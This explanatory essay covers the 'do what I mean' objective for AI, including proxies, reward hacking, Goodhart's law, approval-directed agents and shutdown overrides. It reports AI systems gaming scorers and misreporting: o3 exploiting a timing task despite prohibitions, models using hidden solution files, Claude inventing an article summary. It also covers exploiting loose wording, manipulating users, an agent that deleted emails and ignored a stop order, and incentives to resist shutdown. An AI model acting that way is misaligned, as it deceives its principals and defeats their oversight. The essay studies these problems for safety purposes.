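# What an AI told to do what you mean might actually optimize

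## What "do what I mean" leaves undecided

An AI system given the objective "do what I mean" is supposed to carry out the intent behind an instruction, not only its words. The objective is appealing because many instructions fail by producing what someone asked for rather than what they wanted. But the intent is in a person's head, so the system cannot optimize it directly. It has to work from something it can measure or predict, and the possible choices give conflicting results.

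Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant, "Find me a flat under £1,500 by Friday." The assistant can search listings, write to letting agents and send her messages. It has five plans to choose from:

- A: a flat at £1,490, two hours from her work.
- B: tell her that nothing good fits the cap, and offer a sound flat at £1,560.
- C: a damp flat at £1,450, with the damp left out of the description.
- D: the same damp flat, then weeks of messages that make her glad of it.
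- E: a flat beside the job she left last year.

Plan B is the one she would want. The scores below are invented, and run from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Fits her words? | Her approval when shown the plan | Her endorsement after six months | Answer of an outdated model of her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B | No | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| C | Yes | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| D | Yes | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| E | Yes | 5 | 3 | 9 |

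Her words rule out only plan B, because of a £60 difference. They give no reason to prefer any of the other four, so an assistant that follows them literally might well stop at A. An "approval-directed" agent would follow her approval on first sight and choose C, because nobody has told her about the damp. Her endorsement after six months is highest for D. The flat is as damp as in plan C, where she gave it a 1, but the messages raise her rating by eight points. Under the outdated model, E ranks highest because the model still has her walking to her old office, and B does not come first in any column.

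Schneier and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* that no request can list all its own exceptions. In a joke they borrow from a book on AI by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, someone asks whether there is water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. People get by because a competent listener fills in the rest from context or asks. Schneier and Raghavan want to measure how far AI agents fall short of that listener, and they distinguish two kinds of failure. An agent may read the request literally and return something useless, or it may deliver the right thing but do damage in the process, such as breaking into an airline's database to book a seat. They add that an agent could earn a perfect score on such a test by stalling or by asking the user too many clarifying questions.

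Even an assistant that understands people perfectly can only recover an intent that exists. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of intent in work that people share with AI, distinguishes conditions the user holds but has not expressed from those the user will form only when faced with alternatives. The woman already dislikes damp, even if she hasn't said so. But she may not have had a view on whether a sound flat is worth another £60 a month before she was shown plan B. In that case the assistant has no existing preference to find, and the way it presents the choice may help decide her answer.

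### Proxies, rewards and Goodhart's law

An AI's *principal* is the person or body it acts for, here the woman. A *proxy* is something measurable or predictable that the AI optimizes in place of what the principal meant. Each column of the table is a proxy.

A proxy can mislead without containing any error. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, calls this the "Human-Proxy Gap", in which a system can predict its target accurately, optimize it successfully, and still disappoint the user because the target was only part of what the user needed. The same is true of the flat, where plan C would still win even if the assistant forecast her first reaction exactly.

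Much of today's AI acquires its proxies through *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries something, a person or a program gives it a score, called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward comes from people's ratings or from a model trained on them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out the usual recipe. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then pushes the language model to maximize

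E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the predicted rating of answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a reference copy of it, typically from before this stage of training. The KL term measures how much π differs from that copy, and β sets how heavily the difference is penalized.

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. Plan C is a reward hack on the woman's approval. Wang and colleagues trace such hacks to compression, meaning that a reward reduces everything people care about to one number, so very different behaviour can earn the same score. In their example, a flawed grader cannot tell a valid proof from a fabricated argument. Similarly, the woman could approve equally of a dry flat and a damp one if the damp went unmentioned.

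Hacks of this kind are a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The law is commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The outputs also have an irrelevant feature, at strengths 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, which the reward model wrongly counts as quality. If the reward is 60% acceptability and 40% irrelevant feature, the outputs score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the least acceptable one gets the highest reward.

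Such a slim margin does no harm until optimization gets strong. In the same example, RLHF multiplies each output's frequency by exp(r/λ) and then rescales, so a smaller λ means stronger optimization. If the worst output starts out a thousand times rarer than the best, it is still about 800 times rarer at λ = 0.1. The best output has also become four times more common relative to the middling one, so the training is helping. At λ = 0.002, with the same reward, the worst output is about 22 times more common than the best.

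Gao, Schulman and Hilton looked for this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They optimized against an imperfect reward model and scored the results with a stronger, "gold-standard" one. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found that optimizing harder can eventually lower the gold-standard score. This happened both under reinforcement learning and when they sampled many answers and kept the one the imperfect reward model scored highest.

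There are at least four routes to this result, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) takes from work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- In *regressional* Goodhart, proxy and goal correlate imperfectly, so the top scorer on the one is seldom the best on the other. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will meet this.
- In *extremal* Goodhart, hard optimization leads to unusual cases where the old correlation no longer holds.
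- In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy accompanies the goal without producing it. Good answers may run long because they are informative, but padding an answer does not inform anyone.
- In *adversarial* Goodhart, the system manipulates the proxy itself.

Gao and his coauthors thought their 2022 models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that their scaling laws might fail for models that could. Plans C and D are both adversarial because the assistant tries to change the woman's judgment and leaves the flat as it is.

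Optimizing a proxy doesn't always lead to bad results. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that the outcome depends on whether extreme errors in the proxy are rarer or more common than extreme values of the goal. When they are rarer, picking the top scorer still finds good options. As they become more common, further optimization becomes useless, and then harmful. When the assistant only searches through honest listings, the errors stay modest. Once it also chooses what to leave out and what to tell her for weeks afterwards, its options include some with very large errors.

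### Where the phrase comes from

"Do what I mean" began as a remedy for typing mistakes. Warren Teitelman built a feature called DWIM into BBN Lisp, which later became Interlisp. His *History of Interlisp* dates the feature to 1970, although Xerox's *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1983) gives 1968. As a young programmer, he had been appalled when a Fortran compiler reported that he had misspelled DIMENSION on line 70. He wondered why the compiler did not carry on if it could recognize the misspelling. Years later, while using a teletype with sticking keys, he reflected that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would see what he was trying to type, even without knowing what the program was for.

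When the interpreter encountered a name it did not recognize, it called DWIM instead of stopping with an error. DWIM searched a list of names suited to the context and measured how much each differed from the unknown one, allowing for common typing errors such as doubled or transposed letters. If the match was very close, DWIM made the correction and printed a notice. Otherwise, it showed the user its best guess and requested confirmation. Users could choose a TRUSTING mode, in which DWIM made most corrections without confirmation, or a CAUTIOUS mode. Even in CAUTIOUS mode, DWIM made most corrections if the user did not answer in time.

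The *Interlisp-D Reference Manual* defends all this by arguing that a wrong guess leaves the user no worse off. The error had already halted the program, so the user would have had to step in anyway, and could undo the change. The manual allows one exception, a mistaken correction that triggers something destructive, and says this had not yet happened.

FOLDOC's *DWIM* entry, taken from the hackers' Jargon File, describes one. Teitelman had added DWIM to the command interpreter at Xerox's research centre, PARC, where a colleague typed "delete *$" to clear out old backup files. Finding none, DWIM displayed a message that it was assuming "delete *", which means every file on the disk, and began deleting. The colleague stopped it after about half a dozen files. Other users complained that DWIM suited Teitelman's typing errors but handled theirs badly, and joked that the letters stood for "Damn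 Warren's Infernal Machine". Their complaint resembles the woman's with plan E, because the system relied on a model of someone else.

### The Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy

Correcting a misspelled function name takes almost no knowledge of the user. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, asked how much more an advanced AI would need to know, and ranked the answers in *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an article in the former online encyclopedia Arbital. Most of the levels describe a "Task AGI", which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines as a general AI that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. The hierarchy's recurring example is an order to cure a patient's cancer.

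1. The system has no understanding of human intentions. It may propose a plan that removes the cancer and kills the patient, and somebody has to veto it.
2. "Do What You Don't Know I Dislike." The system has a general notion of what matters to people, such as health. It plans to seal the blood vessels it cuts without anyone raising the point, and needs fewer rounds of questions.
3. "Do What You Know I Understood." The system models the user's beliefs, and reports where it expects a different result from the one the user expects.
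4. "Do What I Know I Mean." The system has a predictive model of the user's psychology, and can work out that the user wants the cancer gone out of concern for the patient.
5. "Do What I Don't Know I Mean." The system notices when some further piece of knowledge might change the user's mind.
6. Extrapolated volition. The system does what it thinks the user would have told it to do if the user were as smart as the system.

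An assistant at the third level would report the damp, which rules out plan C. Plan B requires the fifth level, because the assistant has to notice that the woman might drop her cap if she knew what £1,500 buys. At that level, Yudkowsky advises warning the user rather than acting on the guess, unless one trusts the model a great deal. Plan B follows this advice because the assistant tells her, makes an offer and leaves the decision to her.

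Arbital lists several drawbacks to giving an AI a fuller understanding of what its users intend. The AI's goal becomes more complicated, which makes it harder to train and more likely to break, so it may be safer to use that understanding only to flag doubtful plans produced by a simpler process. An accurate model of human psychology also makes it easier for the AI to deceive people if something else goes wrong. And a system that almost always guesses right encourages users to stop checking when its guesses are right 99% of the time but they need 99.999999%.

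### Knowing an intent and acting on it

A system near the top of the hierarchy could still choose plan C. It uses what it knows about the woman's intent to predict the consequences of each plan, but it chooses among them according to whatever training has shaped it to pursue, and training works through the reward. If the reward was approval on first sight, the system can use its knowledge that she hates damp to decide what to leave out. Better understanding can therefore widen the gap between her intent and the result. Adding the instruction "and do what I really mean" isn't enough, because a system acts on that sentence only as far as its training made it do so. That training needed a score for success, so someone still had to choose between the columns of the table.

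Trained models can recognize what users want and still act against it. METR, which evaluates AI models, describes systems that exploited bugs in their tasks' scoring code in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When asked, the systems disavowed such cheating and showed awareness that it went against what users wanted. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in text games, including a hidden file with the solution. Twelve models cheated in 17% of runs on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 8.5% to 28.5%. A model without instructions about cheating might assume it is allowed to use the file, so a further test on five of the models gives stronger evidence. When the prompt expressly forbade hacking, all five cheated less, but the cheating did not stop.

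The gap in plan C remains even if knowledge and goals can't be neatly separated. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, which treats the old DWIM command as a microcosm of the alignment problem, argues that human intelligence is bound up with human values, and that an intelligent machine's goals would probably have to develop through its own social and cultural upbringing. That is a fair objection to imagining a finished intellect into which somebody inserts a goal. But a large part of a language model's upbringing is training on a reward, and if the reward was first-sight approval, the model was taught to seek first-sight approval.

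## Following the words as spoken

Anyone can check whether the assistant followed her words, which is an advantage over the other four columns. A friend or a court can confirm that £1,490 is less than £1,500 and that the assistant found the flat by Friday, without asking the woman how she feels about it. The assistant also doesn't need a model of her mind, so an outdated picture of her gives it no reason to prefer the flat beside her old office. Later messages could make her glad of the damp flat, but they can't change what she asked for on Monday. That would matter a lot if AI systems became much more persuasive than the people they work for.

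But even a fixed sentence can have two literal readings. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a card-game rule of the form "A and B or C", with no comma to show which parts belong together. Such a rule sets a definite target only once someone chooses a reading, and here the model making the choice also received the points. In one example, a card earned 10 points on one reading and 90 on the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed both readings and took the 90. The experimenters also swapped the scores to detect models that simply preferred one reading. The stronger models tended to switch to whichever reading earned more points, although none did so consistently.

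### What a wish leaves out

Most instructions omit nearly everything the speaker cares about, which is a bigger problem than ambiguity. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates this with the "Outcome Pump", an imaginary machine with no mind that keeps resetting time until a suitable outcome occurs. Its user sets the probability of a reset for each outcome. If heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails 1%, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times out of 100.

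Your mother is in a burning building, and you can't reach her because you are in a wheelchair. The pump doesn't accept English, so you identify her with a photograph and set the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it almost always resets any future in which the user presses it. As you reach for the button, a burning beam falls on you before you can press it.

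If you forbid explosions, your mother might instead fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. You could go on adding clauses about her health, her state of mind and the family dog, but Yudkowsky argues that each clause records one judgment and leaves out the values behind it. You object to the explosion because you expect it to kill her, but the pump has been told only about explosions. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", and that a genie with all of your values would not need to hear the wish. In a preface added in 2024, he says the essay is about how much would have to go into the machine's goals, and was never about what a superintelligence could understand.

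As with a flawed reward model, the damage depends on how hard the machine searches. The pump makes an outcome's final probability proportional to p(1 − r), where p is its ordinary probability and r its reset probability. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that firefighters would bring your mother out one time in ten, and an explosion would throw her clear one time in a million. Even if the pump keeps every explosion and resets 99% of the rescues, a rescue is still a thousand times likelier. The explosion becomes the likelier outcome only if its chance of being kept is more than 100,000 times the rescue's. A mild optimizer with a crude instruction will therefore usually do something ordinary. The danger comes when someone asks for as much distance as possible and the machine can deliver it.

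Adding prohibitions helps with today's models, up to a point. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one task was empty. The prompt mentioned that the scoring code would check only that every task had an answer in the right basic format. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the empty file, read the scoring code and invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

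When the experimenters named the relevant trick and forbade it, every model cheated less except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had started at a low rate. Cheating almost disappeared in a sales task but fell only modestly in coding tasks. The experimenters note that people who deploy these systems would not know every trick in advance, so their prohibitions would be less precise. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning, which improves problem-solving. The rate of exploits rose by between 32% and 170%.

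### Meeting the wording and missing the point

A second experiment by Choi and colleagues separates misunderstanding a request from exploiting it. They gave a model a stock of objects, such as pencils or gold rings, and told it to keep as many as it could but to comply with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct handed over exactly one object in about two thirds of trials (318 of 480), even when it had 10,000 and regardless of the objects' price. Yet when they asked it whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it chose "more than one" every time.

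Gemini 2.0 Flash exploited the same loophole, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models generally gave more than one. Reading "some" as "one" let a model satisfy both the user's request and the competing goal the experimenters had given it. The experiment shows that a model can understand the user and still exploit loose wording when it has another goal, but not that models look for loopholes unprompted.

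A case from METR has no such rival instruction. OpenAI's o3 had to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. BlueDot, an organization that runs AI safety courses, reproduced the task and printed its wording. The score depends on how many seconds the script takes, and it counts only if the resulting model's weights (the numbers that training sets) are within a stated distance of a reference model's. The AI may change anything in its solution folder but may not download software. It can satisfy all of this by copying finished weights instead of training the model.

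METR tried telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack, and ran each prompt 20 times. These instructions had very little effect, and o3 still planned an exploit in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences. When asked about one of its exploits, o3 said ten times out of ten that the plan did not fit the user's intention. When o3 cheated after being told not to, it was also disobeying the wording of the prompt. METR's explanation is that training had rewarded high scores on similar tasks, and o3 kept pursuing them.

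### Who shapes the next instruction

Suppose training fixed that, and an assistant did aim to carry out each request exactly as worded. If its reward adds up over many requests, it still gains when people ask for easier things. Say the woman makes ten requests a month, seven hard and three easy, and the assistant completes 60% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones. It can expect 7.05 successes. If slow replies to hard requests teach her to make three hard ones and seven easy ones, the figure rises to 8.45, although the assistant has become no better at anything. Every request is still hers, and an auditor comparing her requests with the results would see an improvement.

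Two of the settings built by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues come close to this. In one, a customer-service agent has to give every customer a link for rating its performance, but could withhold the link from hostile customers. In the other, an email assistant can tell the user to ignore a message recommending a replacement for the assistant. Every frontier model they tested cheated at least sometimes in most of the eight settings, but the average cheating rates were highest in settings other than these two, including the sales task.

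Rewarding the assistant only for following its current instruction would remove its incentive to make later ones easier, but *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), by the alignment researcher Seth Herd, describes a drawback. An AI whose top priority is fetching the coffee has a reason to stop anyone from giving it a different goal, because it would then not fetch the coffee. Herd would prefer to make it value the next instruction above the current one. It would then accept correction, but it might coerce its principal into giving instructions, and it would have a reason to avoid being shut down. So he adds a ranking: shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, then carry out the last one. He admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack", but notes that current models rank goals fairly well. The ranking puts shutdown first, but it doesn't stop the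 assistant from encouraging easy requests.

### Keeping a literal "stop"

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, has suggested a design built around a system that does what people mean. The system treats an instruction as evidence about a goal it cannot see, and works out which goals would have led someone to give that instruction. It would take "under £1,500" as a sign that a woman is careful with money, but that she might still pay £1,560 for a sound flat. If the true goal is not among those the system considers, perhaps because it has no concept of damp, the results can be arbitrarily bad, and the system may still be quite certain it is right. Shah would therefore add a part that does what people say. If they tell the AI to shut down, it shuts down, even when the rest of the system is sure they are making a mistake.

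This uses words where they work best, because "stop" leaves out far less than "find me a flat". But the Regret Button was also a literal override, and it failed because the pump avoided every future in which someone pressed it. Shah's second part has to obey the order without giving the first part a reason to prevent the order from being given. The principal also has to notice that something is wrong, and the woman has no reason to say "stop" if nobody has told her the flat is damp.

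The override must also be separate from the system it is meant to stop. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let an agent called OpenClaw work on her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and as the agent compressed the contents to fit its working memory, it apparently lost the rule about waiting. It began deleting emails. She used her phone to order it to stop, but the order, like the rule, was just more text for the model to process. It had no effect, and she had to run to her computer.

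### Do what I mean and check

Yue had asked for something close to what Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, calls "do what I mean and check". Herd models this on a good employee. When first asked for a report, the employee repeats back which report it is, where the figures will come from and when it will be ready. An employee told to raise sales of one product avoids a plan that would take those sales from another. An employee who is certain that the boss really wants a holiday still asks before clearing the calendar.

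The AI in this proposal learns what people tend to mean by their words, and its goal is to follow their instructions, including ones they haven't given yet. In the flat search, this goal leads to plan B. Herd argues that this is easier than teaching a machine human values, because the principal can correct mistakes along the way. He expects the method to work only if AI improves slowly enough for people to keep asking questions, and he concedes that such an AI might still manipulate its principal into situations it prefers.

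Checking takes the principal's time. If the assistant has misread a request with probability p, the mistake would cost L, and she would catch it with probability q, then a check is worth making when

q · p · L > c

where c is the cost of interrupting her. Take a 2% chance of a £500 mistake and an interruption worth £1. If she catches eight mistakes in ten, the check saves £8 on average. If she skims and catches one in ten, it saves £1 and only breaks even. A better assistant lowers p, but it also lowers q if, as Arbital warns, she stops checking.

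People may read an assistant's recommendations less carefully after a single exchange with it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat in Chicago or buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the brief. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, follow the answer, and then recommend a lock that would arrive in two weeks when the deadline was one.

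| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who were asked questions felt better understood, and fewer of them requested changes to suit their tastes. But they also felt less need to double-check, and they trusted the assistant most on the topics it had asked about. They accepted 60% of flawed recommendations when the flaw concerned one of those topics, and 43% when it did not. Zheng and colleagues cannot tell how much of this came from being asked and how much from receiving a tailored answer, and the participants were not choosing a flat they would actually live in. Even so, a check on one point seems to have made people less careful about related points that nobody had checked.

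The assistant also chooses the question. "Would you pay £60 a month more to avoid damp?" and "Do you want to break your £1,500 limit?" could each lead her to plan B or away from it. Neither question is false, but neither gives her the option of waiting another week. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) provides a little direct evidence on wording. In it, 15 people used a 100-point scale to rate the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts, each pair having the same meaning but different wording. Average ratings differed by 17.7 points, but the difference was statistically significant for only one pair, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

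Whether an assistant learns to ask leading questions depends on what its training rewards. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) starts with a complete user profile, generates questions that the profile answers, and then removes the answers one at a time. The model learns to ask the questions that would restore them. Because the profile exists before the first question, the model can't do better by changing the user's mind. If training instead rewarded the model when the woman accepted whichever flat came next, the best question would be the one that made her easiest to please.

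## Following the approval a person would give before the result

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later helped to develop RLHF, proposed a design in 2014 that is meant to stop an AI from gaining by making its judge easier to please. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* carries his essay, in which a human named Hugh oversees an AI named Arthur. For every action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered that action at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

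a* = argmax over a of E[R(a)]

Here R(a) is Hugh's rating of action a, and "argmax" means the action that makes the expression largest. Hugh doesn't have to be present, because Arthur predicts the rating he would give.

A goal-directed agent follows a different rule:

a* = argmax over a of E[U(outcome) | a]

where U scores the results. The two rules often agree, since Hugh will usually rate an action by the results he expects. They differ when he can't foresee the results. In chess, a goal-directed player makes the move most likely to win, even if Hugh would call it a blunder, while Arthur makes the move Hugh would think best.

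The woman's first-sight approval, which favoured the damp flat in plan C, is a careless version of this rule. Christiano asks for a considered rating, and in a 2015 follow-up, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he adds that the judge needs to know everything the AI knows. If she hears about the damp, plan C loses its 9, and if she hears about the weeks of messages, plan D loses its 8. Plan B then ranks first with a 6.

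Judging an action is much easier than judging an outcome, because the person judging doesn't need to know more than the assistant does. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To judge the outcome, she has to find out where the diamond is, but to judge the action she only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the AI's evidence. Christiano thinks a few hours at a desk might be enough for many such judgments. He is wary of much longer reflection because it might change what the person cares about.

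How Hugh awards his ratings also matters. Suppose Arthur reaches a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and any other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano proposes penalizing a fatal crossing far more than needless caution. If Hugh rates waiting at a sound bridge at, say, 0.995, the expected rating for waiting rises to just over 0.995, and Arthur waits.

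### What Christiano expected to gain

Christiano mainly hoped that mistakes would do less harm. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. But if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur just becomes a lazy worker, and Hugh will soon notice. "Act-based agents" is Christiano's name for a wider family that includes systems that imitate their users. An Arbital article on them describes a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviours around the right one. Even an agent that understands people only vaguely can predict that they would rather be asked than manipulated. If it asks, they can tell it what else it has wrong.

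The design's builders also don't have to settle on a theory of value or rational choice beforehand, because Arthur does whatever Hugh would approve of in each new situation. Arthur can even change how it reasons, or replace its overseer, if Hugh would approve.

Obedience to a shutdown order follows from the same rule. If Arthur is ordered to turn itself off but believes it would serve people better by staying on, it still shuts down as long as Hugh would rate that action highest. The designs by Herd and Shah had to add this obedience as a separate part. Christiano also discusses Yudkowsky's example of an AI that considers taking its user's brain apart to learn what the user wants. An approval-directed agent needs very little insight to predict that the user would disapprove.

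### Four ways to score a plan

*Wireheading* is getting a high reward by interfering with whatever supplies it. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) compares how three kinds of agent deal with it. A standard reinforcement learner acts to maximize the reward it expects to receive, so it gains by hacking the source. Demski calls this the "easy problem" of wireheading. An "observation-utility agent" avoids it by scoring plans with its current utility function. But if that function depends on how much a human likes the plan, the agent may still gain by manipulating the human, which is the "hard problem". Approval-directed agents, which have the human judge individual actions, are a response to the hard problem.

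In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, who studies the alignment of brain-like AI, rearranged this comparison into four cases.

| What gives the score | The later version scores the plan | The present version scores the plan |
|---|---|---|
| A function in the agent's code | The agent gains by rewriting the function | The present function gives the rewriting plan a low score |
| A human | The agent gains by deceiving or brainwashing the human | The present human gives the brainwashing plan a low score |

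If a person scores an action afterward, the action can change the standards they use to score it. In *User maximization*, Yudkowsky warns that if a user's response is a variable inside the expression an AI maximizes, the designer has told the AI to optimize the user. One example is the assistant that gained when the woman made easier requests.

The woman gave Plan D a 9 after the messages had changed her mind. Suppose that on Monday the assistant shows her a plan to rent her a damp flat and then persuade her to approve of it. She hasn't received any of the messages yet, so she rejects the plan.

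This argument covers changes that an action would cause once the assistant carried it out, but not what happens while she reads the proposal. Omitting the damp from Plan C is enough to get her approval now, so nothing has to change her mind later. Christiano accepts a version of this problem. He writes that if people rate some of the agent's proposals to train it, a highly optimized proposal could distort the judgment of anyone who merely looks at it. He notes that some researchers think this makes the whole approach unworkable.

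Another problem arises if Arthur learns from examples. In one version, Hugh can rate past actions whenever he likes, and Arthur predicts the ratings he would enter. But someone else might enter ratings in his place. In the worst case Christiano describes, Arthur acts on the ratings it expects from an intruder, and those actions give the intruder the chance to enter them.

### A learned stand-in for the judge

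Hugh can't inspect every plan Arthur considers in advance. Byrnes points out that a person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, and that useful work by advanced AI would probably take billions or trillions of evaluations. Arthur may also frame its plans in concepts that nobody else understands. It therefore needs a learned model of Hugh's ratings, and Demski asks how anyone could trust that model.

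Christiano argues that a model that gets many details wrong should still predict that Hugh doesn't want to die and that he likes to be consulted when the AI is unsure. According to Christiano's comment below the Arbital article, Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that a system trained to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, but get their idea of utility slightly wrong. The top-rated action could then kill them. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human, though he allowed that it might only look comical because humans are making the comparison.

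Ryan Carey, another commenter, suggested when each of them might be right. If an agent picks from the sorts of actions people ordinarily take, an action close to a good one is probably also good. If it searches for the action with the highest predicted rating, it may find a strange one that rates highly only because of an error in the model. This is extremal Goodhart again, with the predicted rating as the proxy.

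Yudkowsky developed his doubts in a 2018 exchange with Christiano. He expected a system trained to do something to mostly do it but have "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary but get a badly wrong response. Image classifiers already had this weakness, and he didn't think more computing power would remove it. Christiano expected researchers to find and fix such problems on smaller systems, where failure isn't catastrophic. Nobody had built the more capable systems they were discussing, but Christiano guessed there was more than a one in three chance that alignment is the kind of task whose solutions keep working as AI grows more capable. He understood Yudkowsky's guess to be below 10%.

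Training on approval may also fail to produce an approval-directed agent. Christiano warned in 2014 that a system that maximized his reported approval in every test might not do so elsewhere, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making them reliably maximize it. He thought then that this would probably rule out building Arthur by a blind search over possible agents. He later decided that such a search could probably work, and made it a priority to identify the obstacles.

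### Searching for plans that fool the judge

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the design would be unwise even if the stand-in copied Hugh perfectly, because Hugh makes mistakes and a strong search will find them. Turner imagines a mother who can choose whether her son becomes "value-child", who cares about working hard, or "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. Evaluation-child gains from anything that would fool her, and an AI that seeks high evaluations is in the same position. The AI could exploit even a judge who is long dead, such as Albert Einstein, if it can predict what he would have said.

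As with the Outcome Pump, the danger depends on how hard the agent searches. Suppose one plan in a million has a description so misleading that the judge would give it a 10. An agent that looks at 20 random plans has a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding one. With 10 million plans, the chance is over 99.99%, and the agent will choose the misleading plan because no honest plan scores as high. Turner grants that an approval-directed agent searches over single actions, and that a short list of actions would be fairly safe. But he expects a smart agent to find and use actions that fool people if an action can be as complex as three paragraphs of English, and the woman's assistant writes messages at least that long.

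Christiano's 2014 essay proposes to solve this by making Arthur's thinking approval-directed too, so that Arthur takes each reasoning step because Hugh would approve of it. Hugh wouldn't approve of a step such as "look for an action that Hugh will misjudge", so Arthur wouldn't look for one. One reader objected that Hugh can also misjudge reasoning steps, so the proposal only moves the errors from actions to reasoning steps. A small step may be easier to judge than a finished plan, but only if Hugh can see what the step is for.

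Rohin Shah accepts that an agent which explicitly searches for high ratings may exploit the judge. He doubts that value-child is safer, because somebody has to give the child those values and may get them slightly wrong. The mother might end up with an "almost-value-child" who loves a challenge and keeps signing up for harder courses and getting worse grades. Likewise, an AI meant to care about diamonds might care about pictures of diamonds because a trainer once mistakenly rewarded it for a picture. Shah also thinks a flawed judge can be good enough, as long as the agent can't exploit its flaws.

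Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a judge that can withstand an agent of comparable intelligence. He also expects imperfect values to do less harm than an imperfect judge. Value-child can be fooled about what counts as hard work, but he has no reason to search for ways to fool himself. This difference helps only if the training gave him roughly the right values. If it taught him to want pictures of diamonds, he will pursue them just as hard, and there will be no judge to stop him.

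### A judge who knows less than the agent

Even a judge who can't be fooled may not understand what the agent proposes. Byrnes imagines an AI inventing nanotechnology that considers whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The AI can't use a model of its supervisor to judge whether that is a good idea, because the supervisor doesn't know what the phrase means. Demski similarly asks how approval-directed agents could compete with agents that plan ahead for themselves.

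Christiano concedes the limit in his Arbital essay, where he writes that the quality of decisions depends on "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". But he thinks Hugh's effective ability can be much greater than it first seems:

- Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after long thought, so the imagined Hugh can spend days on a decision that Arthur makes in seconds.
- Hugh can judge small steps. In chess, he might rate Arthur's choice of which line to explore next instead of its final move. If Arthur makes billions of such choices, the whole system can play much better than he does.
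- He can use computers, human assistants and earlier versions of Arthur. Each Arthur could help him to oversee a slightly more capable successor.

Yudkowsky doubts that combining many overseers of modest ability produces a wise one. He imagines a huge number of people who each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra but not calculus. Together they might invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives, by following rules they didn't understand. But then none of them could tell whether the resulting system was using the method for good or ill, so their good intentions wouldn't guide it. Christiano replied that he aims to combine weak agents in a way that adds ability without adding a dangerous search, and that he doesn't assume good parts always make a good whole. He suggested testing on simple tasks whether people can break up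 difficult thinking this way.

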